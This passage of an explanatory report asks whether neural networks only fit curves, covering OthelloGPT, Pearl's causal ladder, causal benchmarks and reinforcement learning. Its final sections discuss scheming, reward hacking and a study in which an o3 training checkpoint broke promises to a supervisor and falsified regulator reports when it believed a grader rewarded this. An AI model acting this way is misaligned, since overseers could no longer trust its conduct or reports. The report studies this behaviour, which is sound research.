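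*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that early linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, while flexible probes were wrong 1.7 to 4.6 per cent of the time in the deeper layers. But the flexible probes could have been computing the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model's activations, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99 per cent accurate from the fourth layer on. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour rather than whether it belonged to the player about to move.

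The best evidence that the network uses this internal board comes from editing it. Researchers changed the activations so that a probe would read one disc as belonging to the other player. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

A 2024 analysis by Jennifer Lin and others, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, examined how the model keeps track of the board and found units that apply small local rules. One unit responds when a player has just moved on square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically and found that short rules described 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5 fairly well.

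To test the rules, they switched off the units associated with one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to less than a hundredth of its former value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore mattered for their own patterns, but the network usually had other ways to recognise the move.

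Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello, using different move orders that lead to the same board. Their transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A network of the same design not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures, training on the game had not given the network a tendency to base its predictions on the board state.

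Other results in the same paper, however, show that the network trained on Othello had evidently learned something reusable about the board. When the team trained both networks to judge which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. Part of the explanation for these conflicting results is that different boards can allow the same legal moves. The network was more likely to treat two boards alike when they allowed the same moves, and when the team trained models to draw the board, wrong drawings often still allowed exactly the right moves. Predicting legal moves does not require knowing the whole board, so the network may have kept only part of it.

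The training games also make a difference. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and others that a network trained on championship games instead of random ones could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a few of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues found that the network trained on random games gives illegal moves a low probability, though this rises to 7.1 per cent near the end. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones in its activations, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the network uses that information.

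The two descriptions of the Othello network are therefore compatible. The editing experiments show that the network uses an internal board, and the work on individual units shows that many local rules help maintain and read that board. The network has more structure than a table of positions, but less than a short statement of the rules of Othello.

### Rough rules and disordered networks

Language models also seem to do some of their arithmetic with rough rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found units that respond to simple features of a problem, such as an answer in a certain range or with a certain remainder after division, and raise the probability of every answer with that feature. For 36 + 59, one unit might support everything from 90 to 99 and another everything that ends in 5. Neither unit adds the numbers, but 95 is the only answer that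 both support. Switching off the units that matched a given problem reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other units.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). In three models with six to eight billion parameters, they found that the activations for a number lie on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. The models appeared to add by combining these circles, much as Nanda's small network did, and intervening on the helix affected their answers. One would expect a system that uses a circle with ten positions to contain a unit that responds to every sum ending in 5, so the two papers may describe the same mechanism at different levels. Rough rules are enough for an exact answer if they determine both the last digit and the right group of ten, so the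 practical danger lies with numbers that the rules do not cover.

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made a broader claim about disorder in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied small networks that each draw one picture by computing the brightness or colour of every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They trained others of the same design to draw the same pictures, using gradient descent.

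The networks produced almost identical outputs but worked differently inside. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing one parameter could open the mouth without altering the rest of the face, whereas in the trained network, it tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture together. The researchers call the trained network's internal structure a *fractured entangled representation*. They suspect that large models have it too and that it makes them worse at generalising and learning new things.

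The experiment proves that networks can produce perfect outputs and still be organised very differently inside. It is much weaker evidence about how large models are organised. Each trained network had a single finished picture as its target, so nothing in the loss rewarded it for treating the mouth as a separate part. The bred networks descended from a long series of networks that people had selected for the other pictures they produced. A language model trains on a huge variety of text, which may push it towards reusable parts in a way that training on one picture cannot.

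### Models that have learned to fit

Some networks learn a function that itself fits data. Each input to such a network is a small data set together with a question. For example, a prompt might list taxi rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres with fares of 5, 7 and 9 euros, followed by a question about the fare for 5 kilometres. The answer is 13 euros. If the listed fares are 5.50, 7 and 8.50 euros, the answer is 11.50 euros. A network that gives both answers has fitted a different line each time, although its parameters stayed the same.

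In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts like these, but with 20 input numbers per example instead of one. Each prompt used a new random linear function, and the networks predicted new outputs about as accurately as least squares. Networks trained on prompts built from other kinds of functions, such as decision trees and small neural networks, also did well.

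A network can match the accuracy of least squares while using a different procedure. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues compared such networks with several known procedures in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022). The networks' predictions were closest to those of gradient descent, exact least squares, or least squares with a penalty on large weights, depending on the number of layers and the noise in the data. Probes could also recover intermediate quantities that these procedures calculate.

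A learned fitting procedure has limits that come from its own training data. The transformer in Garg's 2026 study of probes had learned to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study is 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the study's own sampling error and τ² is how much the true effects differ between studies. If two studies have σ² of 1 and 4, the first should count four times as much as the second when τ² is 0, but only a third more when τ² is 8. The network isn't given τ² and has to estimate it from the results.

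On data like its training data, the model's error was within 3 per cent of that of an ideal method that knew τ². When sampling error became the main source of variation, the model's error was 2.1 to 2.6 times that of the ideal method. Its estimates were still useful, but a statistician's formula would not have needed retraining for the new conditions.

General language models can fit examples in a prompt too, though not always well. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three of them 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of those positions, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

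Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller, Frank Hutter and colleagues turned the idea into TabPFN, a practical tool for tables of data. They trained a transformer on millions of synthetic tables, generated by random processes they had designed. A user supplies a table with known outcomes and some new rows, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without changing its parameters. The version published in *Nature* in January 2025 was meant for tables of up to 10,000 rows, and TabPFN-2.5, released that November, raised the limit to 50,000. The network's inductive bias comes largely from the synthetic tables, so the developers set it by choosing how to generate them.

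## Judging whether a model can answer questions about cause and effect

Judea Pearl's complaint about "just curve fitting" was that a model can predict well and still be useless for working out what would happen if someone intervened. Claims that curve fitting limits a model's ability to answer causal questions rely largely on his argument, which combines mathematics with an assumption about what models learn from.

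### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. He uses smoking to illustrate them in *Turing Award Winner*, an interview on the podcast The Peterman Pod.

- *Seeing* (association): how long do heavy smokers tend to live? Records of people who chose for themselves whether to smoke can answer this.
- *Doing* (intervention): how long would people live if someone made them smoke five packs a day?
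- *Imagining* (counterfactuals): a man of 80 smokes five packs a day and is still alert. Would he be as alert if he had never smoked? His survival is evidence about his constitution, and the answer has to take it into account.

P(Y=1 | X=1) is the probability that Y is 1 in cases where X happens to be 1. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. To calculate it from a full description of a system, one replaces whatever normally determines X with the value 1 and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

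Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y matches X 90 per cent of the time. In a long record, both are 0 in about 45 per cent of the rows, both are 1 in another 45 per cent, and they differ in the remaining 10 per cent. At least three mechanisms could have produced this record.

| Mechanism | Chance that Y=1 when X happens to be 1 | Chance that Y=1 when someone sets X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
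| X is a coin flip, and Y copies it with 10 per cent errors | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is a coin flip, and X copies it with 10 per cent errors | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X copies a hidden coin flip exactly, and Y copies the same flip with 10 per cent errors | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Setting X changes Y only under the first mechanism. All three mechanisms produce the same data, so a method that uses only the data must give the same answer for all three and be wrong about at least one, even with more data or a larger network.

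An experiment can distinguish these mechanisms. If someone sets X to 1 in 20 trials, Y should be 1 about 18 times under the first mechanism and about 10 times under the others. A function fitted to the results of such trials estimates P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) directly, with the same loss and optimiser as before, so the obstacle was how the original data arose rather than the fitting.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They showed that for almost every system of causal mechanisms, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

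One of their examples is a drug that helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which only the resistant patients have. In the records, 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. A model fitted to the records could predict survival accurately as long as doctors kept prescribing in the same way, but using its predictions to justify giving everyone the drug would be disastrous.

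Experiments leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose half the patients die in both the treated and untreated groups of a trial. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have survived. The trial results are the same in both cases, but for a patient who took the treatment and died, the chance of surviving without it is zero in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

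Bareinboim and colleagues add that the theorem still allows some causal conclusions to be drawn from passive records. In the drug example, someone who knows that resistance influences both prescriptions and survival can record it and correct for it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and none of the others do, which gives 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25. Without it, the survival rates are 70 and 30 per cent, which gives 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40. Both answers are right, but the knowledge that made the correction valid had to come from outside the records.

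### How Pearl's position changed

In his 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, Pearl called the limits of association "a mathematical fact, not opinion". Pearl (2018) also listed seven tasks that he considered out of reach for systems that learn from associations. The mathematics is sound, but it applies to deep learning as a whole only if training data contain nothing but associations. That assumption was reasonable for the image classifiers he had in mind.

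Three years later, Pearl (2021) argued more about strategy in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, contrasting "data fitting" with "data interpreting", which also uses models of how the data came about. He allowed that learning from raw experience alone might describe evolution, but thought it too slow for practical use. When Covid-19 broke out, for example, people had to act on sparse and unreliable data, and relied on existing models of how epidemics spread. He recommended combining the two approaches.

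ChatGPT led Pearl to make a larger concession. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI programs were still on the first level of his ladder of causation, he replied that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had not considered that training text might contain causal information. A model learns to predict the next word from associations between words, but the text may report the result of an experiment or explain what would have happened otherwise.

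Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle about a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at their captain's signal. Would the prisoner have lived if the first soldier had held his fire? ChatGPT began with remarks about the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it explained that the second soldier's shot would have been enough, and Pearl gave that answer an A+. He still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He said it would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure, because "It won't generalize."

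In the same interview, Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A program that learns chess by playing observes the results of its own moves, so it has data on interventions. But he said that it cannot infer anything about a move it has not tried, or predict the joint effect of two actions from the effect of each. He is right that the data alone do not determine the answer in such cases. If two fertilisers each add a tonne to a harvest, using both might add two tonnes, one or none. A fitted function will still give a prediction for the untried combination, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the model's inductive bias, as with any other new input.

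In the Peterman Pod interview, Pearl says that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because their training text consists of "world models authored by you and me". For example, doctors interpreted the data on smoking and wrote articles, and the language model summarises what they wrote. This is compatible with his 2023 statement, because the theorem limits what follows from associations alone, and text contains more than associations. Pearl is still not optimistic about these systems. In January 2026 he discussed why they will not lead to artificial general intelligence with the podcast host Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*.

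The theorem leaves open whether a language model only repeats causal conclusions or has also learned to draw new ones. Text contains many worked examples of causal reasoning, and a model that had learned the method would predict them better than one that had not. On The Peterman Pod, Pearl proposed testing a system by giving it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run some experiments, and seeing whether it can act as an automated scientist. He thinks today's models would fail "without access to the Internet articles".

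### Tests with written questions

Most of the early evidence came from written questions. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions on all three levels. It builds each question from a formal causal model, so it can calculate the right answer. Scores rose quickly once developers trained models to work through problems step by step. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports accuracy of 92 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 89 per cent for OpenAI's o1 on a sample of 100 questions.

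In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and found the same trend. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5 per cent, GPT-4 71.0 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning 94.7. GPT-5.5 also scored 94.1 per cent on CLadder's published question sets when nonsense words replaced the ordinary nouns and 95.2 per cent when the causal relationships contradicted common sense, scores that remembered facts about the world cannot explain.

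Remembered facts about CLadder might help a model answer its questions. Clarke's team trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, such as their length, certain phrases, and whether the first probability mentioned was larger than the second. It scored 87 per cent. On one type of question, the right answer depended only on whether the wording was negative, and the forest got every one right. Copies of CLadder questions are widespread online, so the training data of recent language models probably includes some. Four small open models that had scored between 52 and 64 per cent all exceeded 94 per cent after training on 16,000 examples.

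The team then deleted information that a proper solution requires. Removing the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes could also have large effects. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

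These results show that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the models cannot reason causally when they have all the information. A person would also guess from the story if a number were missing, and comparing the first two probabilities is the correct method when no hidden cause interferes. The surface features also do not explain every score. On counterfactual questions about systems without randomness, like the firing squad, the random forest scored 48.6 per cent, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0.

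Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. All the commercial models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, again no better than guessing. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning differ greatly in ability, so their nearly equal scores suggest a problem with the questions or the prompt, which required a one-word answer, rather than with the models. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1 per cent, so CounterBench evidently has surface patterns too.

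Other written tests give different results. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 99.88 per cent on problems up to 11 reasoning steps deep, with no worked examples in the prompt. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) found that a model with 14 billion parameters, after further training on generated causal problems, also improved on CLadder and three other tests. Clarke's team objects that the study did not check whether the model had learned shortcuts. Written questions with short answers are evidently a weak test of causal reasoning, because a model can often get the answer without that reasoning.

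### Tests in which models run experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test much closer to Pearl's proposal. The test puts language models in charge of simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. Each system has about 25 controls, and the model must find out which to change and by how much. The names and units are realistic, but the team assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide, and the answer for a particular system cannot be in any training text.

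The model can run up to 15 experiments. In each one, it either observes 400 units as they are or sets any controls it likes on 400 new ones. It can write programs to analyse the results. Its recommended fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the improvement of the best known fix. For full credit, the model must also identify most of the causal relationships correctly.

The team compared 12 models on 54 systems. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on 43 per cent of them, GPT-6.1 Sol on 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models each earned full credit on less than 4 per cent. Astra found a working fix for 53 per cent of the systems, compared with 13 per cent for a procedure that tried controls at random.

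Some of the systems would mislead anyone who relied on associations. In one group, following the associations in the records meant moving a control in the wrong direction, yet Astra fixed 56 per cent of these systems. It fixed 61 per cent of those in which two controls worked mainly in combination. But when the loss had two independent causes, or when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, no model fixed more than 6 per cent.

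Chen and colleagues also traced where the attempts failed. In its first run, Astra tested a control that mattered, on its own and in the helpful direction, in 89 per cent of the systems, but it tried a complete working fix in only half of them. In the rest, it was usually missing a second control or the right dose. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results, because the models saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Astra could see the whole history, its full-credit rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent.

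A simple script fixed 51 per cent of the systems, almost as many as Astra, the best language model. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested the most promising ones. People had written it for this task, whereas Astra had to plan its investigation from a written description. Still, the result shows that a crude use of associations can achieve a lot when experiments follow.

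The models did better when someone else had framed the question. In a second part of ACED, they had four turns to gather evidence and answer questions about what causes what, or which treatment would help without harming a protected group. Claude Opus 5.5 got up to 94 per cent right. When models answered a larger set of such questions without any data, they scored between 38 and 58 per cent, so the wording alone was not enough to reveal the answers. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, also shows rapid progress. In one set of results, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 81.0 per cent and GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1 per cent.

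Pearl's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic for the best current models, at least on simulated systems with a limited number of controls. These models probably learned how to plan an experiment from human writing, so they still relied on human knowledge. But they learned about a particular greenhouse from their own experiments, which is not "summarising world models made by people". The same methods worked across ten fields with randomly assigned causes, which also counts against his 2023 remark that such a system would have to start from scratch on each new problem.

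### Where the theorem still applies

The theorem applies fully to a model trained only on passive records, such as a hospital system that predicts survival from past treatments. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that in the worst case, for one family of systems, a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about associations, but the information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. Unlimited passive data would not supply that information. Before using such a model to choose treatments, a hospital needs either trial data or a defensible account of why past patients got the treatments they did.

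The theorem does not limit every fitted model. Developers can fit a model to the results of experiments or to text that reports them, and a fitted model can run its own experiments. In each case, the model gets causal information from a source other than passive records, so the theorem does not rule out causal conclusions.

In the coin example, even the best language model cannot determine from the record of X and Y alone what would happen if someone set X to 1. It should say so, and perhaps ask how X got its values. A confident answer of 0.9 should count against the model, even if it turned out to be right.

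## Judging systems trained by reward, and claims that they have aims

Reinforcement learning, which Pearl placed partway up his ladder, also differs from the taxi receipts example in a more basic way, because nobody supplies the desired output. Instead, a *grader* scores each output the model produces. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, or it may be a second network, called a reward model, that developers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers.

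Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to training on text. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calculates that for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, it took about 5 per cent as many processor hours as the initial training. For Beam, a model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many hours as the initial training. Processors spend much of that time generating answers, so reinforcement learning's share of the actual calculation is smaller than its share of the hours. Lambert also reproduces an estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which initial training fell from 67 per cent of their computing in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while later training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

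### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the function that assigns a probability to each possible output is called a *policy*. For an input x and an output y, the two kinds of training change the parameters θ in these directions:

- supervised: ∇ log p_θ(y | x), where y comes from the data
- by reward: R(x, y) × ∇ log p_θ(y | x), where y comes from the model

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, R is the reward, and ∇ is the gradient. The supervised direction reduces the usual loss, −log p. The second formula multiplies the same gradient by the reward. Its average over everything the model might output is the *policy gradient*, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest.

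Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. To make C more likely, supervised training raises C's score by the learning rate times 1 − 0.2, and lowers each other answer's score by the learning rate times that answer's probability. The table compares this update with the average update from reward.

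| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Supervised update towards C | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.80 |
| Average update if only C earns a reward of 1 | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| Average update if B and C each earn 1 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

When only C earns a reward, the average update is exactly one fifth of the supervised one, because the model gives C one time in five and then receives the full supervised update. The other four times, the reward is zero and nothing changes. With a learning rate of 1, the supervised update would raise the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.46, and the average reward update would raise it to 0.24. Developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that wrong answers also move the scores, but this doesn't change the average update.

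So far, training by reward looks like supervised training on examples that the model wrote and the grader selected. Davis, whose essay on "function approximators" this report mentioned at the start, defends this comparison. On this view, a high reward is like training on the same answer several times, and a negative reward is like training in the opposite direction.

The comparison fails when two answers earn the reward. Supervised training would match the proportions of B and C in its data, but the expected reward is the same for any split between them, as long as the model never gives A. The more common answer still gets the larger push, as the last row of the table shows. If training follows the average update in small steps, B has about 82 per cent and C about 17 per cent by the time A has fallen to 1 per cent. Nobody chose that split, which came from the starting probabilities and the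 update rule.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. Each solution's probability changes in proportion to its current value, much as in biologists' equations for competing populations. The paper is about preventing models from collapsing onto a few strategies. One common precaution is to penalize moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the best policy in the example keeps B and C at their original ratio of 3 to 2, so the split comes from earlier training.

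The other difference is that the model's behaviour determines its next training examples. The five points in the line-fitting example stayed the same throughout, whereas here every update changes which answers the model will produce and the grader will score. If C began with a probability of one in a million and A earned half a point, training would probably settle on A before the model had ever produced C. Someone who wants to know why such a model behaves as it does needs the grader, the tasks, the starting model and preferably a record of what it tried, because there was no fixed data set to examine.

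The claim about training therefore needs a small amendment for these systems. Developers still adjust a function step by step, but they do so until its outputs score well, with no data for it to match.

### Davis's case against inner goals

Words like "reward" and "training" suggest an animal that wants treats. Davis thinks they mislead people, and tries to show this with a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate of the future score for every combination of a situation and an action. A table is useless for a game like Pong, where positions and speeds vary continuously and the same situation almost never occurs twice. The researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which could give similar estimates for similar situations, and Davis considers this account very different from a story about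 evolving a digital brain.

Davis also argues that a loss function means nothing apart from the data. Someone who fits a line by least squares does not expect the line to contain a representation of squared error. The loss only determines how the choice of line depends on the points. By this argument, it would be just as odd to expect a network to adopt its loss function as a goal, or to treat it as a failure when the network doesn't.

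Davis is criticizing a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Yudkowsky compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but did not make them want that for its own sake. People want food, sex and company, which used to lead to descendants, and many now use contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that even long training on an exact loss function would not make a system try to minimize that loss in new circumstances, and would probably leave it with other goals.

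Davis agrees that fitting does not put the loss function inside the model, but disagrees about whether to expect goals at all. Davis expects people to build dangerous agents on purpose, with fitted functions as components, and thinks one is less likely to emerge inside a fitted function. One of Davis's examples is a system that learns which actions increase the money in a bank account and searches for the best ones. It would commit fraud if fraud paid, even though its network had generalised exactly as expected.

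The evolution analogy is weak in one respect that favours Davis, because evolution could act on behaviour only through genes and survival, while developers can correct a network's output on billions of chosen examples. Developers have less of this control when they train by reward, because they choose the tasks and the grader but the model generates the examples.

Davis's critics reply that the phrase "function approximation" leaves out how the function is computed. A good chess function has to give good moves in positions nobody has seen, and looking ahead finds them so effectively that training might well produce a network that looks ahead. The model in Davis's example can only represent a line because it has just two parameters, but a network with billions of parameters can carry out procedures, including the least-squares fitting that some transformers learned to do on the examples in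 a prompt.

They also point out that low loss shows only that a model fits its training examples, not how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on insecure code, for example, learned to be hostile. Davis accepts this too, but wants people to discuss it as a question about generalisation, which depends on the data and the inductive bias, rather than about a creature's hidden wishes.

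That seems right as advice about where to look for evidence. It doesn't show that claims about aims are empty, because they can help us predict behaviour. A modest definition is enough for judging a model. A system has an aim, in some range of situations, if it changes its behaviour when a different action is needed to bring about the same result. A habit lacks this flexibility. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) tested a program that had been rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It did not have the aim of getting the coin, although its training scores suggested that it did.

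### What a reward strengthens

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* explains why such results should not be surprising. A reward is a number in the update rule. In the three-answer example, the reward changed the scores of the answers, but the model never received it as an input and had no need to represent it. Rewards strengthen whatever computation led to the rewarded output. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a passage with Turner's example of a cleaning robot, which might learn to grab rubbish whenever its camera shows some near the centre of the picture. The robot would earn high rewards without aiming for reward or even cleanliness.

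A model does not necessarily aim for something just because the grader would have rewarded it. For example, if a drug would have produced an enormous reward but the model never took it during training, no update strengthened a tendency to take it.

Turner's argument counts against the claim that a model trained by reward must want reward, and against the claim that it must want what its developers intended. It leaves open which computations training will strengthen. One possibility is the strategy of working out what the grader is checking and doing that. A model whose training data includes a lot about how developers train AI could happen to try this strategy, and the update rule would reinforce it like any other that scored well.

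### Counting possible goals

Some people have tried to settle the matter by counting possible goals instead of running experiments. They worry about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training to protect aims that its developers would have removed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a cautious version of the argument in a 2023 report. A capable model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well until training was over, while a model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims needs much more specific goals. If we know little about which goals training favours, and most of the goals that would earn high reward lead to scheming, we should take scheming seriously.

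In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that large networks always overfit, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new cases than fit the data and succeed. They think the mistake is to assign equal probability to possibilities just because one can list them.

Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, the reasonable guess is that he went to a Chinese one. Now suppose he also played golf recently, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong guess about his leisure activities, but that tells us little about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that training avoids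 overfitting does not show that it avoids scheming. Someone would have to show that whatever steers training away from overfitting also steers it away from scheming.

Belrose and Pope are right that the count is weak evidence, since an inductive bias can pick out one polynomial from the infinitely many that fit five points. Counting can still be informative if we count the right things. Madhow and Wang's result about random networks works because they count parameter settings, which are closer than functions to what training searches, but nobody knows how to count the parameter settings that correspond to a goal.

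But Carlsmith is right that their argument offers no positive reassurance. Inductive bias might favour honest models or scheming ones. A bias towards simplicity does not settle the question, since people disagree about which is simpler. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do makes scheming less likely. He granted that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count, and said he would rather see that evidence.

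### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A 2024 study of a chess network found evidence that a network can contain something like planning. In the systems Davis describes, such as AlphaGo, programmers wrote the search and used networks to generate candidate moves and evaluate positions. Erik Jenner and colleagues investigated whether a network might also look ahead on its own. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its search switched off, so the network had to produce each move in a single pass.

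The researchers used puzzles with one clearly best line of play that a weaker network failed to solve. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the team could alter those for one square and measure how much the chosen move changed. Altering the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect. The team also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead, after Leela's move and the opponent's reply, with 92 per cent accuracy.

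Because the team intervened on the network as well as probing it, this is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves to choose its current one. But the look-ahead was short, and the puzzles were ones in which looking ahead helps. The finding does not show that the network runs a general search that compares many lines of play, and it is even less relevant to whether the network wants to win. It does refute the idea that a fitted function can only react to the surface of its input, which removes one reason to think that such a function could not pursue an aim.

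### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested directly for one particular aim, *reward-seeking*, which they define as conditioning behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score by cheating. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeking model may behave very well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

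As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give the same outputs. The team therefore had to create a conflict. Stating it in the prompt would not have worked well, because capable models often recognise such statements as a test. Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain feature f and that another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. Their measure is

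grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

Suppose one copy believes that the grader prefers f and uses it 70 per cent of the time, while the other copy uses it 20 per cent of the time. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative for a model that followed the other authority and near zero for a model that ignored both. Comparing the two copies also cancels out any effect of reading about a feature simply bringing it to mind.

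The team applied this to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as between two equivalent ways of writing a loop. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

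They then tried something more serious. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026):

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
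|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent is close to the late model's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though those same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

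The measure also gave the expected results on models whose tendencies the team knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version had an average gap of 86 points on one style feature, compared with 33 for the original. Three other versions had each been trained to please a different party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and each favoured that party on short programming tasks.

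By the modest definition above, the late o3 model had an aim in these situations. It acted differently when a different action would have satisfied the grader, because of what it had learned from documents and without any reward for the new behaviour. This counts against the part of the claim about limits that concerns aims. The model is still a fitted function, but that description would not have led anyone to predict the difference between 87 and 9 per cent.

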